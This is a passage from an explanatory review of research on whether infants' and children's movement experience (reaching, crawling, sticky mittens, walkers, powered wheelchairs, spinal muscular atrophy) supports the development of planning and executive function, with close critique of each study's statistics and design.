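| 4 | Maze | Avoid a trap at the next level | One level |
| 5 | Maze | Avoid a trap two levels down | Two levels |
| 3 to 10 | Bar transport | Choose the grip that ends comfortably (24% at three, 95% at ten) | One movement |
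| About 15 | Tower puzzles | Solve them as well as adults | Up to a few dozen moves |

These tasks all have short horizons compared with a plan that spans months. Even a long tower problem takes only minutes, with all the pieces in view and rules that never change. A student who decides in January to save for a trip in August has to estimate the cost, keep the goal in mind while busy with other things, and turn down cheaper pleasures. None of the tasks in these studies measures that kind of planning, so even a strong link between movement and puzzle-solving wouldn't show whether movement helps people plan over months.

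Most studies of movement and thinking are even less direct, because they measure executive function rather than planning itself. A child can be good at waiting and remembering but unable to work out a sequence of steps.

### Why researchers have to control for age

Almost all skills improve as children get older, so in a group of children of different ages, those who are better at one skill tend to be better at almost any other. Researchers measure the strength and direction of such a relationship with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means that children who score high on one skill are no more or less likely to score high on the other.

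Take an invented example. A researcher measures how far children aged three to ten can jump and how many words they know. The two correlate 0.5, and each correlates 0.7 with age. To find out how they are related in children of the same age, the researcher calculates a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} \;=\; \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} \;=\; \frac{0.5-0.7\times 0.7}{1-0.7^2} \;=\; \frac{0.01}{0.51} \;\approx\; 0.02$$

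Here $x$ is jumping ability, $y$ is vocabulary and $z$ is age. Age alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between jumping ability and vocabulary, which is almost all of the 0.5. So among children of the same age, good jumpers know hardly any more words than bad ones.

Rooney and Claxton (2026), in *The Relation Between Fine Motor Skills and Executive Function in Two-Year-Old Children*, tested 33 children aged 25 to 35 months. They measured executive function with a card-sorting game on a tablet. A child might first put big elephants in the big box and little ones in the little box, then play a "silly game" with the rule reversed. The researchers also gave two tests of fine motor skill. The grasping test included tasks such as undoing buttons. In the visual motor integration test, children copied shapes, folded paper and threaded beads.

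| Fine motor test | Correlation with age | Correlation with executive function | The same, controlling for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual motor integration | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Grasping | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Most of the correlation remains after accounting for age, unlike in the invented example. The children were all within a year of each other, and executive function correlated only 0.34 with age, so age could not explain much. The remaining correlation for grasping was not statistically significant, so a result of this size could easily arise by chance. But with so few children, even the correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. When Rooney and Claxton put age and both motor tests into one statistical model, both tests predicted executive function. These results therefore don't show that grasping matters less than copying and threading.

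A bigger problem is that tests of motor skill and tests of executive function overlap. To copy a tower of blocks, a two-year-old has to remember what the experimenter asked for and resist knocking the tower down, and she needs the same abilities for the card game. *Towards a better understanding of the association between motor skills and executive functions* (Maurer and Roebers, 2019) found that in five- and six-year-olds, difficult motor tasks required more executive function than easy, practised ones. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because a hard motor test is partly a test of executive function.

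Language is another possible explanation. *Evaluation of Potential Developmental Precursors to Executive Function in Young Children with Motor Delays* (Cunha, Babik and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 children who were late to develop motor skills. Those who did better on the same card game at about age four had handled toys more with both hands since about their first birthday, but they had also been ahead in language. At age four, scores on the card game correlated 0.70 with fine motor skill and 0.71 with spoken language. The correlation with gross motor skill (large movements such as walking) was 0.36 and not significant. These figures are very uncertain, and the study left out eleven children whose physical or cognitive impairments prevented them from doing the assessment, although they could have provided the most evidence about the effects of limited movement.

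### Reaching and self-control at eighteen months

Another way to control for age is to test children of the same age. In *An Embodied Account of Early Executive-Function Development*, Gottwald, Achermann and colleagues (2016) tested seventy 18-month-olds. Each child picked up a toy and put it into a box that was either large and close or small and further away, while a motion-capture system recorded the child's hand.

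The researchers measured the top speed of the first part of each reach, from when the hand began to speed up until it first slowed down. This part is too short for a child to correct much, so it depends largely on what she prepared before moving. Gottwald, De Bortoli Vizioli and colleagues (2017) used the same measure with children a few months younger. They found that the difficulty of placing a toy affected how 14-month-olds reached for it, so children of that age already prepare for more than the reach itself.

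Uppsala University's *Young children with good motor control are faster learners* (2016) also describes three tests of executive function that the 18-month-olds did. In the first, an experimenter put a sparkly toy near each child and told the child not to touch it. The children waited seven seconds on average, out of a possible thirty. In the second, they had to find a toy in one of four drawers. In the third, a toy lay under a transparent lid that opened at the press of a button, but most of the children tried to grab the toy through the lid.

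Children who reached faster waited longer before touching the forbidden sparkly toy and were better at finding the toy in the drawers. Temperament does not easily explain this, since we would expect an eager child to reach quickly but also to touch the forbidden toy sooner. The link may be weak, though. In a sample of 70, a correlation of about 0.24 would be statistically significant, but reaching speed would then account for only about 6% of the variation in self-control.

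Gottwald's paper argues that reaching and executive function develop from a common source, the need to control one's actions. If so, a child who is good at reaching will tend to have good executive function even if practising reaching does nothing to improve it. The paper therefore gives less clear support for sport and active play in preschool than Gottwald did when she told the university that the results were a strong argument for them.

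### From first steps to middle age

Finnish researchers have followed the 12,058 children of the Northern Finland 1966 Birth Cohort for much longer. *Infant motor development is associated with adult cognitive categorisation* (2006) compares the age at which cohort members first stood unsupported with their performance on psychological tests at 33 to 35. Among 104 adults, those who had stood earlier were better at sorting things into categories, which the researchers used as a test of executive function. Age at standing did not predict verbal learning or visual memory.

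Ridler and colleagues tested the executive function of adults from the same cohort and scanned their brains (*Fronto-cerebellar systems are associated with infant motor and adult executive functions*, 2006). Among 93 people without psychosis, those with more advanced motor development at age one tended to have better executive function some thirty years later, and denser grey matter in several areas that control movement, including the cerebellum. Some of the brain areas linked to early motor development were also linked to adult executive function. The researchers found none of these links in 49 people with schizophrenia, who on average had developed motor skills later and had poorer executive function.

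Good executive function at 34 cannot have made anyone stand early as a baby, but early standing need not have caused good executive function either. A baby who stands at ten months instead of twelve gains two months of practice, which is little compared with the more than thirty years of practice both babies have had by age 34. Early standing seems more likely to be a sign of a nervous system that is developing well, which also helps with executive function later.

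Diamond (2000), in *Close Interrelation of Motor Development and Cognitive Development and of the Cerebellum and Prefrontal Cortex*, gives a reason to expect such a common cause. She argues that the cerebellum, usually associated with movement, works together with part of the prefrontal cortex. She also points out that motor skills take as long to mature as cognitive ones, and that disorders that disrupt cognitive development often disrupt motor development too. If one brain system serves both, differences in how well it works will show up in both kinds of test.

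The two Finnish papers draw on the same cohort, so the second does not independently confirm the first. With 93 people, even a correlation of about 0.2 would be statistically significant.

### The study that found almost no relation

Wunsch and colleagues compared motor and cognitive planning more directly than any of these studies. Participants did three grasp-planning tasks: moving the bar, moving the plunger, and pushing a wooden sword into a box. The children pretended to be pirates during the sword task, but the adults did it without the story. The sword lay in different directions, and for some directions, participants had to grip it awkwardly at the start to finish comfortably. Participants also did three executive-function tasks: the Tower of Hanoi, a mosaic task in which they copied patterns with coloured blocks, and an attention test. In the children's version of the attention test,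 they picked out ducks with a particular feature.

Performance improved with age, as everyone expected. The researchers then calculated the correlations separately within each one-year age group, which is another way of controlling for age. Averaging their results over the eight groups of children gives these figures:

| | Bar transport | Sword rotation | Grasp height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
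| Mosaic | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Only the correlation of 0.22 between the mosaic and the bar was statistically significant. The Tower of Hanoi row matters most because it compares motor planning with cognitive planning, and its correlations are close to zero. This is evidence against the theory that motor planning helps cognitive planning develop. If it did, we would expect seven-year-olds who are good at planning grips to be at least somewhat better at the tower than others their age.

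But each age group had only 21 to 27 children. With 21 children, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance about three times in four, so the results for any single age are very weak evidence. Wunsch and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the whole sample was large enough to reveal even fairly small correlations. The averages in the table are more reliable, but each still has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so they rule out a strong relation between the scores but not a weak one.

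A more serious difficulty is that the grasp tasks barely correlated with each other. Among children of the same age, the average correlations were 0.14, 0.07 and 0.06, so a child who planned her grip on the bar was hardly more likely than her classmates to plan her grip on the sword.

Suppose all three tasks are equally good measures of one general ability to plan movements. An average correlation of 0.09 between them would then mean that each task correlates only 0.3 with that ability, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Even if the ability completely determined children's performance on the Tower of Hanoi, no grasp task could correlate more than 0.3 with tower performance. If the ability correlated 0.5 with tower performance, which would be an important finding, each grasp task would correlate at most 0.15 with tower performance, and a study of this size would miss such a correlation about half the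 time.

The tasks may have been poor measures for several reasons. Children had only three critical attempts with the bar, and the researchers scored each child as passing or failing. Sessions usually took more than an hour and a half, and some took two and a half hours, so three-year-olds may have lost interest in how their hands ended up. Alternatively, there may be no general ability to plan movements, and children may learn to plan each kind of grip separately. Wunsch and colleagues lean towards this explanation. It would count against the theory that cognitive planning develops from motor planning, because there would be no single motor ability for it to develop from.

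Stöckel and Hughes reached a different conclusion in *The relation between measures of cognitive and motor functioning* (2015), a study of 40 children aged five and six. Children who were better at planning their responses in the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi, were also better at planning their grasps. But Wunsch and colleagues found a correlation between bar transport and the Tower of Hanoi of only 0.11 at age five and 0.07 at age six. The puzzles differ and both samples were small, so either the choice of puzzle or chance could account for the disagreement.

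Researchers also disagree about which parts of executive function are related to movement. Gottwald and colleagues found a link with both inhibition and working memory. In *Predicting the Development of Executive Functions in Preschool Age*, children whose parents reported early motor difficulties, such as not walking along the furniture by their first birthday, later had poorer inhibition but not poorer working memory. Later motor difficulties, such as trouble using scissors, were associated with poorer working memory but not poorer inhibition. In a review of the field, Hamilton (2016) concluded that motor skill is only weakly linked to executive function and predicts social skill more reliably. A weak link would explain why small studies relate movement to different parts of executive function.

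### What a correlation can show about cause

Even if a much larger study found a clear correlation between planning grips and solving puzzles in children of the same age, there would be several possible explanations. Practice at planning movements might have taught the children to plan in general, or better executive function might have helped them plan their movements. Wunsch and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered less when they had to handle objects at the same time, which suggests that planning a grip uses some of the capacity needed for memory. A common cause, such as a faster-maturing brain or parents who play with their children a lot, could also produce the correlation without either skill affecting the other.

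Researchers could test the embodied account by assessing the same children every few months. The account would gain support if a child's grasp planning usually improved shortly before her puzzle-solving, and rarely after it. Repeated tests could also reveal the temporary dip in cognitive planning that Musculus and colleagues predict while children adjust to a changing body. In the data of Wunsch and colleagues, success at bar transport stalls between ages five and eight. Scores on the Tower of Hanoi, which are comparable only from age seven, rise steadily until ten. But each child took the tests only once. If children have their dips at different ages, the averages could rise smoothly even though every child got worse for a while.

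Better observational data would still not settle whether humans need embodied experience to become planners. Nearly all the children in these studies could move around, handle toys and learn from the results. If planning requires a certain amount of such experience, and almost every child gets more than enough, then differences in experience between children may have no effect on how well they plan. Similarly, among well-fed children, those with the biggest appetites are not necessarily the tallest, even though all children need food to grow. The near-zero correlations reported by Wunsch and colleagues are therefore compatible with the claim that embodied experience is necessary. A strong correlation would not establish that claim either, because embodied experience could help children plan without being necessary.

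## Experiments that change what infants and young children can do

A correlation between movement and thinking can have many causes, but researchers can rule most of them out by giving a randomly chosen group of children a new way to act and leaving the rest as they were. Psychologists have put Velcro mittens on babies, sat them in wheeled walkers and lent toddlers small electric vehicles. Most of these experiments measured what children understood about events lasting a few seconds, so they provide only indirect evidence about long-range planning.

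### One kitten that walked and one that rode

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and let them see only inside a round, lit chamber with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. A bar connected it to a small box that carried the other kitten, so the second kitten moved and turned with the first. Bermejo and colleagues (2020) describe sessions of three hours a day. Both kittens saw nearly the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement, which made the riding kitten a yoked control. Engineers have since tried similar comparisons with machines.

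Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side. Those that had ridden stepped down on either side, as if they could not tell the difference. They also failed to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. Seeing the world move was evidently not enough to teach them to guide their movements by sight.

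This impairment affected the next step rather than a sequence of steps, and the riding kittens behaved normally after two days of running around in the light. Besides withholding experience, the box may have taught the kittens to ignore what they saw, because their view changed regardless of how they moved their legs. A kitten that sat still and watched something interesting might have done better.

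Hein later reported that kittens cannot learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they have learned to guide their walking by sight. This is developmental learning, because one skill makes the next one possible to learn. But human babies learn to reach for things some months before they can crawl, so not every learner needs to acquire the two skills in the order that kittens do.

### Letting three-month-olds pick things up

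When three-month-old babies try to pick up a toy, they mostly knock it away. The psychologist Amy Needham and her colleagues gave babies mittens covered in one side of Velcro and toys covered in the other, so that a toy stuck to the mitten as soon as a baby touched it.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) used these "sticky mittens" to test whether picking things up helps babies understand what other people are doing. They measured how long the babies looked at events. Babies lose interest in an event they see repeatedly, so a baby who looks longer when something changes has probably noticed the change. Each baby watched a person reach for one of two toys until she lost interest. The toys then swapped places, and the person reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Half the babies had played with the mittens for 200 seconds beforehand, and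 they looked longer when the person reached for the other toy. The other half, who got the mittens only after the test, showed no such difference.

Woodward and the psychologist Sarah Gerson later repeated this result and added a group of babies who watched someone else handle the toys, which did not have the same effect. The comparison resembles the one with the kittens, although the babies who watched did not feel the toys on their own hands.

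Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, tested whether the mittens gave babies the idea of a goal or only helped them apply an idea they already had. They gave 20 three-month-olds three minutes with sticky mittens, another 20 three minutes with ordinary mittens, and a third group of 20 no training. All the babies then watched a person reach in an arc over a barrier to get a ball. Once the babies had lost interest, they saw the person reach with the barrier gone, either straight for the ball or in the same arc, which was now an unnecessary detour.

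Only the babies who had worn sticky mittens looked longer at the detour. Their three minutes of training could not have taught them that people go around obstacles and otherwise take the direct route, because the table they played at had no barriers. Skerry and colleagues then gave sticky mittens to 52 more babies and moved the barrier out of the way for half of them, so that the person's arc was a detour from the start. The babies in that half looked equally long at both kinds of reach, presumably because they had never seen the person as trying to get the ball efficiently. The researchers conclude that picking up toys helped babies recognise what the person wanted, and that babies already expected people to pursue their goals efficiently.

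### What babies understand without any training

If babies already have this expectation, researchers should be able to detect it without mittens. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested 152 three-month-olds without any training. They suspected that picking up a ball is confusing to watch because the grip and the weight are invisible. In their main experiments, the person therefore only touched the ball, which lit up and made a soft sound.

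| What the babies saw first | Number of babies | Average looking time, detour | Average looking time, direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches over a barrier; ball lights up at a touch | 20 | 15.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| The same reaches with the barrier out of the way | 20 | 8.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Reaches over a barrier; hand stops 2 cm short and the ball lights up half a second later | 20 | 15.3 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
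| Repeat of the first condition | 26 | 12.2 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Repeat of the third condition | 26 | 11.4 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Untrained babies looked longer at the detour when they had first seen the person reach over a barrier and her touch had an immediate effect. The preference disappeared when a gap of two centimetres and half a second separated her reach from its effect. The researchers registered their predictions before repeating the experiment, and the people running the repeat did not know which videos each baby was watching.

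Liu and colleagues also found that earlier experiments may have underestimated what untrained babies understand, because the person in Skerry's videos wore a mitten that hid the shape of her hand. When a person picked up the ball with a bare hand, untrained babies looked somewhat longer at the detour (9.7 seconds against 8.0). When she wore a tight glove, the difference was too small to be reliable.

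These findings count against the strongest version of the embodied account, in which a child gets the idea of a goal from her own successful actions. They do not establish that the idea is innate, because a three-month-old has already spent many hours watching other people's hands and has moved her own limbs, even if she has never picked anything up. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge the simpler explanation that babies may notice that an object has vanished from the path of a familiar reach without expecting the reach to be efficient. A baby who understands why someone reached over a barrier may also be unable to plan such a reach herself.

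The effects of training are also narrow. Liu and colleagues point out that trained babies see a reach as aimed at a toy only if the person wears the same mittens and reaches for toys the babies have just played with. If the training had taught babies a general idea about goals, we would expect them to apply it to new toys too.

A later experiment came a little closer to planning by training a two-step action. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, taught 80 nine-month-olds to use a cane to pull in a toy that was out of reach. Half learned this before being tested on whether they understood an adult's goal, and half learned it after. In this kind of test, an adult goes for one of two toys and the baby then chooses between them. A baby who has understood the adult's goal should tend to choose the same toy. Babies who had already learned to use the cane did better,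 especially if their parents had reported that they were not yet good at using one thing to get another. Training in a two-step action thus helped babies understand a similar action by someone else. The test did not measure whether it also helped them work out other two-step problems.

### Whether the mittens teach babies to reach

Needham originally aimed to help babies reach earlier. In her first study, babies who had used the mittens for ten minutes a day for two weeks made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a review of 17 studies, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) found the evidence for this effect weak. Only five studies had tested it on independent groups of babies. Two found an improvement immediately, one found it two months later on a different measure, and two found none.

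Even the favourable results were hard to interpret. In one study, the share of time that babies spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% with sticky mittens, but only from 5% to 12% when parents brought the toys to the babies' hands. The mittens group started ahead, so its babies might have improved faster anyway. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones and found that, after training, only the babies in ordinary mittens reached significantly more than untrained babies. Practice at touching objects seems to have been at least as useful as having them stick to the mittens.

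van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, carried out a larger test with 96 Swedish babies. They announced in advance that they expected the mittens to work. They randomly assigned 32 babies to sticky mittens, 32 to watching a parent move the toys, and 32 to no training, and recorded the babies' hand movements with sensors. Parents reported an average of about an hour and a half of training over the two weeks.

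| Group | Reaches before | Reaches after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 | 49% |
| Watching a parent move the toys | 74 | 114 | 54% |
| No training | 84 | 133 | 58% |

The mittens made no difference to successful reaching. All three groups reached successfully about 50% more often at the second visit because they were two weeks older. Without the other two groups, this gain would have looked like an effect of the mittens.

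The effect on how babies understand other people is more consistent. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies that found it, but one of these, by Liu and colleagues, involved no training, so the number should be five. It is odd that the mittens change how babies see someone else's reach if they do not make babies better at reaching. Perhaps a few minutes with the mittens teach a baby the simple fact that a hand can move a thing by touching it. She might also learn this by watching, if the event is clear enough. This would explain why the babies in Liu's study needed no training when the ball lit up at a touch.

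### Crawling, walkers and being carried

A baby who can crawl can choose where to go. In *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of research on early experience, Chen and Monroy (2026) describe several differences between babies who can crawl and babies of similar age who cannot. Among 96 nine-month-olds, the crawlers were better at using what they remembered in a new situation. In a comparison of 24 crawlers with 24 non-crawlers, the crawlers were better at telling an object from its mirror image. Mothers of 20 babies reported that their babies got angrier at being held back after they had started to crawl. This anger suggests that the baby now has a goal and minds being kept from it, which looks like a growth in agency.

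But babies who crawl early may be ahead in other ways, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the studies of older children. The psychologist Joseph Campos and his colleagues, among them David Anderson, tried to address this by including babies who could not crawl but had used a baby walker at home, a seat on wheels that a child can push around. In tests such as searching for a hidden toy, these babies performed more like crawlers than like other non-crawlers. This suggests that moving around matters more than the maturity needed to crawl. However, parents had decided who got a walker, and parents who buy walkers may differ from those who don't.

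A later trial, described by Chen and Monroy, removed this doubt for one ability. Its researchers randomly assigned 30 six-month-olds who could not yet move around to practise in a walker or to a control group. The babies who practised became better at telling an object from its mirror image, compared with both their own earlier performance and the control group. Here, movement itself seems to have caused the improvement. Imagining an object from another side may help with planning, because a planner has to predict what she would see after moving. But it is only one small part of planning, and the trial was small.

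Finding one's way to something out of sight is closer to planning. In two experiments with 72 babies, researchers tested whether babies could use landmarks to find their mothers in a large space. Babies needed at least 12 weeks of crawling experience to do this consistently. They got worse when they began to walk, even after months of crawling, but then needed only about seven weeks of walking to master the task. They had evidently kept some of what they had learned but could not immediately use it with a new way of moving. This setback resembles the temporary dip that Musculus and colleagues predict in children's planning. But the researchers did not control when each baby started to crawl or walk, so the results do not establish that movement caused these changes.

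Janette Benson and Ina Užgiris compared acting with being carried more directly. They hid an object while a baby watched, and the baby then crawled or was carried to the other side of the hiding places. Babies found the object more often after crawling. A likely reason is that a crawling baby looks where she is going and so keeps track of the place, whereas a carried baby looks at whatever is interesting. If so, a carried baby who kept her eyes on the hiding place might do just as well, which suggests that a learner might get the same benefit from choosing where to look. The same explanation may apply to the riding kittens.

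### Giving children a vehicle

Some children cannot crawl or walk because of conditions such as cerebral palsy. A small powered wheelchair can let them explore for the first time, at an age when other children are running about. If moving around is important for learning to plan, these children should have more to gain than babies who are about to crawl anyway.

*Relationships between Cognitive Functioning and Powered Mobility Device Use* (Pellichero, Kenyon and colleagues, 2021) reviews 17 studies of people of all ages, half of which had six or fewer participants. The strongest trial in children was by Jones and colleagues (2012), who gave powered wheelchairs to young children with severe disabilities for a year and compared them with a control group. Parents gave the children daily chances to use the chair and avoided telling them what to do. The children with wheelchairs became much better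 at getting around than the control group, but the two groups' cognitive scores did not differ.

Bottos and colleagues (2001) gave wheelchairs to 29 children whose condition affected all four limbs. After six to eight months the children could drive better, but their IQ had not changed. IQ compares a child with others of the same age, so a stable IQ means these children kept learning at about the same pace relative to their peers. The study had no control group, so we cannot tell whether their IQ would have fallen without the wheelchairs.

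Three other studies in the review did report better cognitive test scores after training, but two followed one child each and the third followed three children. Studies this small usually have no control group, and researchers are more likely to write up a child who improved than one who did not.

A more recent trial, Logan, Sloane and colleagues' *Powered Mobility Device Use and Developmental Change of Young Children* (2023), enrolled 24 children aged one to three who had or probably had cerebral palsy. Each child had two vehicles at home for eight weeks each, in random order: the Explorer Mini, a small powered device with a joystick, and a toy car with a large switch. The researchers tested the children before, between and after the two periods with the Bayley Scales, a standard set of tests of early development.

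Every child in the trial had a vehicle, so Logan and colleagues compared children who drove for more than 480 minutes in eight weeks with those who drove less. With the Explorer Mini, the 11 frequent drivers gained more than the 12 others in communication and in large movements. The two groups did not differ significantly in cognition. Four of the 11 frequent drivers and six of the 12 others improved their cognitive score by at least 10%. With the toy car, the researchers found no significant differences on any scale.

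Families decided how much each child drove, so random assignment does not help with this comparison. A child who is developing quickly may enjoy driving more and ask for it more often. Pellichero and colleagues describe two studies, with 50 and 26 children, that make this more plausible. Scores on a test of spatial perception, planning and problem-solving accounted for 74% and 57%, respectively, of the variation in how much help the children needed to drive. If children who already plan well become better drivers, a link between driving and development may partly reflect the effect of thinking on movement.

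The frequent drivers also got little practice compared with toddlers learning to walk. They spent about 14 hours in the Explorer Mini on average over the eight weeks, and none spent much more than 21. Toddlers take more than 2,000 steps and fall 17 times in an hour, according to research cited by van den Berg and colleagues, and they do this every day for months. The lack of a cognitive effect after so little driving is therefore only weak evidence that movement doesn't matter. The one-year trial by Jones and colleagues is harder to dismiss, although it was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

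### Why a higher score may be ordinary growth

In *Promoting agency and communication through powered mobility*, Gijbels, Ingraham and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. Over 6 to 12 weeks, ten children aged one to three with motor disabilities had up to 12 sessions with the Explorer Mini, a powered mobility device, in a laboratory full of toys. Their average raw score for cognition on the Bayley Scales rose by 18.5 points. They also made more happy sounds and fewer unhappy ones as the sessions went on.

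A raw score depends on how many tasks a child can do, so it normally rises with age. The untrained Swedish babies reached 58% more often after about two weeks. Children with disabilities often develop more slowly, but they do develop, and these ten were several months older by the second test. We would expect their raw scores to rise even if they had never sat in the vehicle.

Scaled scores deal with part of this problem because they compare each child with others of the same age. The average child scores 10 on each Bayley scale. If a child learns new things but falls further behind her age group, her raw score rises while her scaled score falls. In the ten-child study, the average scaled score rose from 3.0 to 4.4 for cognition and by 0.9 points for understanding language. The other five scaled scores hardly changed.

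The gain in cognition is better evidence than the raw scores, but it is not strong evidence. Gijbels and colleagues tested only for improvement, and found a probability of 0.025 that chance would produce a gain this large. The more usual test, for change in either direction, would give about 0.05, the conventional limit for significance. The children had also visited the laboratory about a dozen times by then, and may have been less shy with the people and the toys. They probably had therapy at home or elsewhere between visits. Each session also included an hour of play with a parent and at least two attentive researchers, which might have helped the children even if the vehicle had not moved. The researchers acknowledge that without a control group they cannot say what caused the gains.

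An ideal control group would get the same visits, toys and adult attention, but the children would ride in a vehicle that somebody else steered, like the passive kitten in the kitten carousel experiment. This would be hard to justify to parents, because their children could have been driving instead.

### How far these experiments are from long-range planning

None of the experiments described here used planning over many steps as its outcome. The table shows what each one asked of the learner.

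| Experiment | Learners | What the researchers changed | What the learner had to do in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and Hein | 10 pairs of kittens | Whether a kitten walked or rode | Step down on the safer side |
| Skerry and colleagues | 112 babies, three months | Three minutes of picking up toys | Watch another person's reach |
| Chung and colleagues | 80 babies, nine months | Practice with a cane | Choose a toy after watching an adult |
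| Walker trial | 30 babies, six months | Practice in a walker | Tell an object from its mirror image |
| Jones and colleagues | Young children with severe disabilities | A year with a powered wheelchair | General tests of development |
| Logan and colleagues | 24 children, one to three years | Type of vehicle and order of use | General tests of development |

One reason is that the children were too young for the mazes and tower puzzles that psychologists use to test planning. The oldest child in Logan's trial was about three when it ended. Researchers could have given the older toddlers two-step problems, such as getting a tool in order to get a toy, but they would have had to test the children again years later to use longer problems.

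Such a trial would also have to be much larger. If early mobility improved children's planning by 0.3 standard deviations, the equivalent of 4.5 points on an IQ scale, researchers would need about 175 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few clinics see that many toddlers with severe motor impairments, and researchers are still planning trials in specific conditions, such as spinal muscular atrophy.

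It would be cheaper to find the children from completed trials and give them planning tests at school age. But many in the control groups will probably have got wheelchairs by then, so the tests would compare children who started to move around early with children who started a year or two later.

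## Children who grew up with little movement, sight or language

Some children grow up with very little movement because of illness. They are the closest thing to a test of the claim that humans need embodied experience to learn to plan, since researchers cannot keep a healthy child from moving for years. One person who planned well without embodied experience would refute the claim, but a child who moves little and plans badly would not confirm it, because her illness may also have affected her brain, her schooling or her ability to take a planning test.

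The ideal person to study would have a healthy brain and normal senses but would never have controlled a movement, and nobody fits that description exactly. Researchers have most closely studied children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that weakens the muscles but leaves sensation intact.

### What children with SMA can and cannot do

People with SMA have no working copy of the SMN1 gene, which makes a protein that motor neurons in the spinal cord need to survive. As these neurons die, the muscles they control waste away. A similar gene, SMN2, makes a little of the same protein, so people with more copies of SMN2 usually have a milder form of the disease.

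Doctors divide SMA into types by when it begins and what a child learns to do. The ages and life expectancies below come from *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) and apply to people who do not receive the drugs that became available from 2016.

| Type | First symptoms | Movement | Life expectancy without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before birth | Almost none | Less than 6 months |
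| I | Before 6 months | Never sits without support | Less than 2 years |
| II | 6 to 18 months | Sits, but never walks | 10 to 40 years |
| III | After 18 months | Learns to walk, but may later need a wheelchair | Into adulthood |
| IV | Adulthood | Walks | Into adulthood |

Type I also weakens the muscles for breathing, swallowing and speaking. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most severely affected children communicate mainly with eye movements and throaty sounds, and often only their parents understand them. Children with type II can talk, and some early studies found that they had larger vocabularies than other children their age.

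A child with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) still has a body and ways to act. A girl with type II who wants a ball on the far side of the room can ask her brother to fetch it and tell him if he brings the wrong one. But she does not crawl, walk or climb, and she handles objects much less than other children do. If she learns to plan normally, then planning does not require those activities, though it might still require acting and seeing the consequences.

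### Hidden toys and intelligence tests

If children learn to keep track of places by crawling, as Benson and Užgiris's experiment might suggest, those who have never crawled should be bad at keeping track. Rivière and Lécuyer tested this in 2002 with 12 two-year-olds who had type II spinal muscular atrophy. They hid a toy in one of three cups on a table and turned the tabletop 180 degrees before letting the child search. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, report that these children did as well as four groups of healthy children aged eighteen months to three years.

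The second study, *The C-not-B error* (2003), compared 14 children with type II SMA and 14 healthy children, all 29 months old. An experimenter held a toy in one hand and passed the hand under three cloths in turn, leaving the toy under the second, where it made a visible bump. Healthy children tended to search under the third cloth, where they had last seen the hand disappear. The children with SMA searched under the second cloth.

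Rivière and Lécuyer suspected that the healthy children reached before they had thought about it. Healthy children did much better when the researchers made them wait before searching. In the researchers' later study, *Effects of arm weight on C-not-B task performance*, weighing down healthy toddlers' arms also helped. Arterberry (2017) tried arm weights on 24-month-olds. The weights did not help at first, but after one attempt the children wearing them searched better than chance.

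The children with SMA may have searched well because reaching was hard work for them, which gave them a good reason to predict the result of each reach first. If children needed a lot of easy movement to learn to think before acting, these children should have searched poorly, although the tasks involved only a single reach.

The same psychologists, with Maya Hickmann, found a similar pattern in language. In *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language* (2009), 12 children with type II understood words such as "in" and "under" as well as 12 healthy children did, and were better at producing the words for "in front of" and "behind".

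Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) carried out a much larger study, *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy*. They compared 96 patients aged 6 to 18 (18 with type I, 58 with type II and 20 with type III) to 45 healthy siblings and 59 children from other families. The patients' average IQ was 110 on a test of reasoning about patterns, where the general population averages 100, and 104 on a broader test. Scores did not differ between the types, and adolescents with the disease scored higher than healthy adolescents on verbal tests. The researchers thought the adolescents had made up for their physical limits by acquiring knowledge.

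These results are strong evidence that children can develop normal intelligence without walking, but weaker evidence about the most severe cases. Of the 261 patients the researchers originally identified, 128 had died, mostly from type I, and they excluded another six because of language difficulties. Zappa and colleagues add that the 18 children classed as type I had first shown symptoms at an average age of six and a half months, so many were probably on the border with type II.

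Normal intelligence is also not the same as normal planning. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies, and the tests it lists include no tower puzzles or mazes, which are used to measure planning. The closest evidence comes from tests of executive function.

### What a study of 48 adults could have missed

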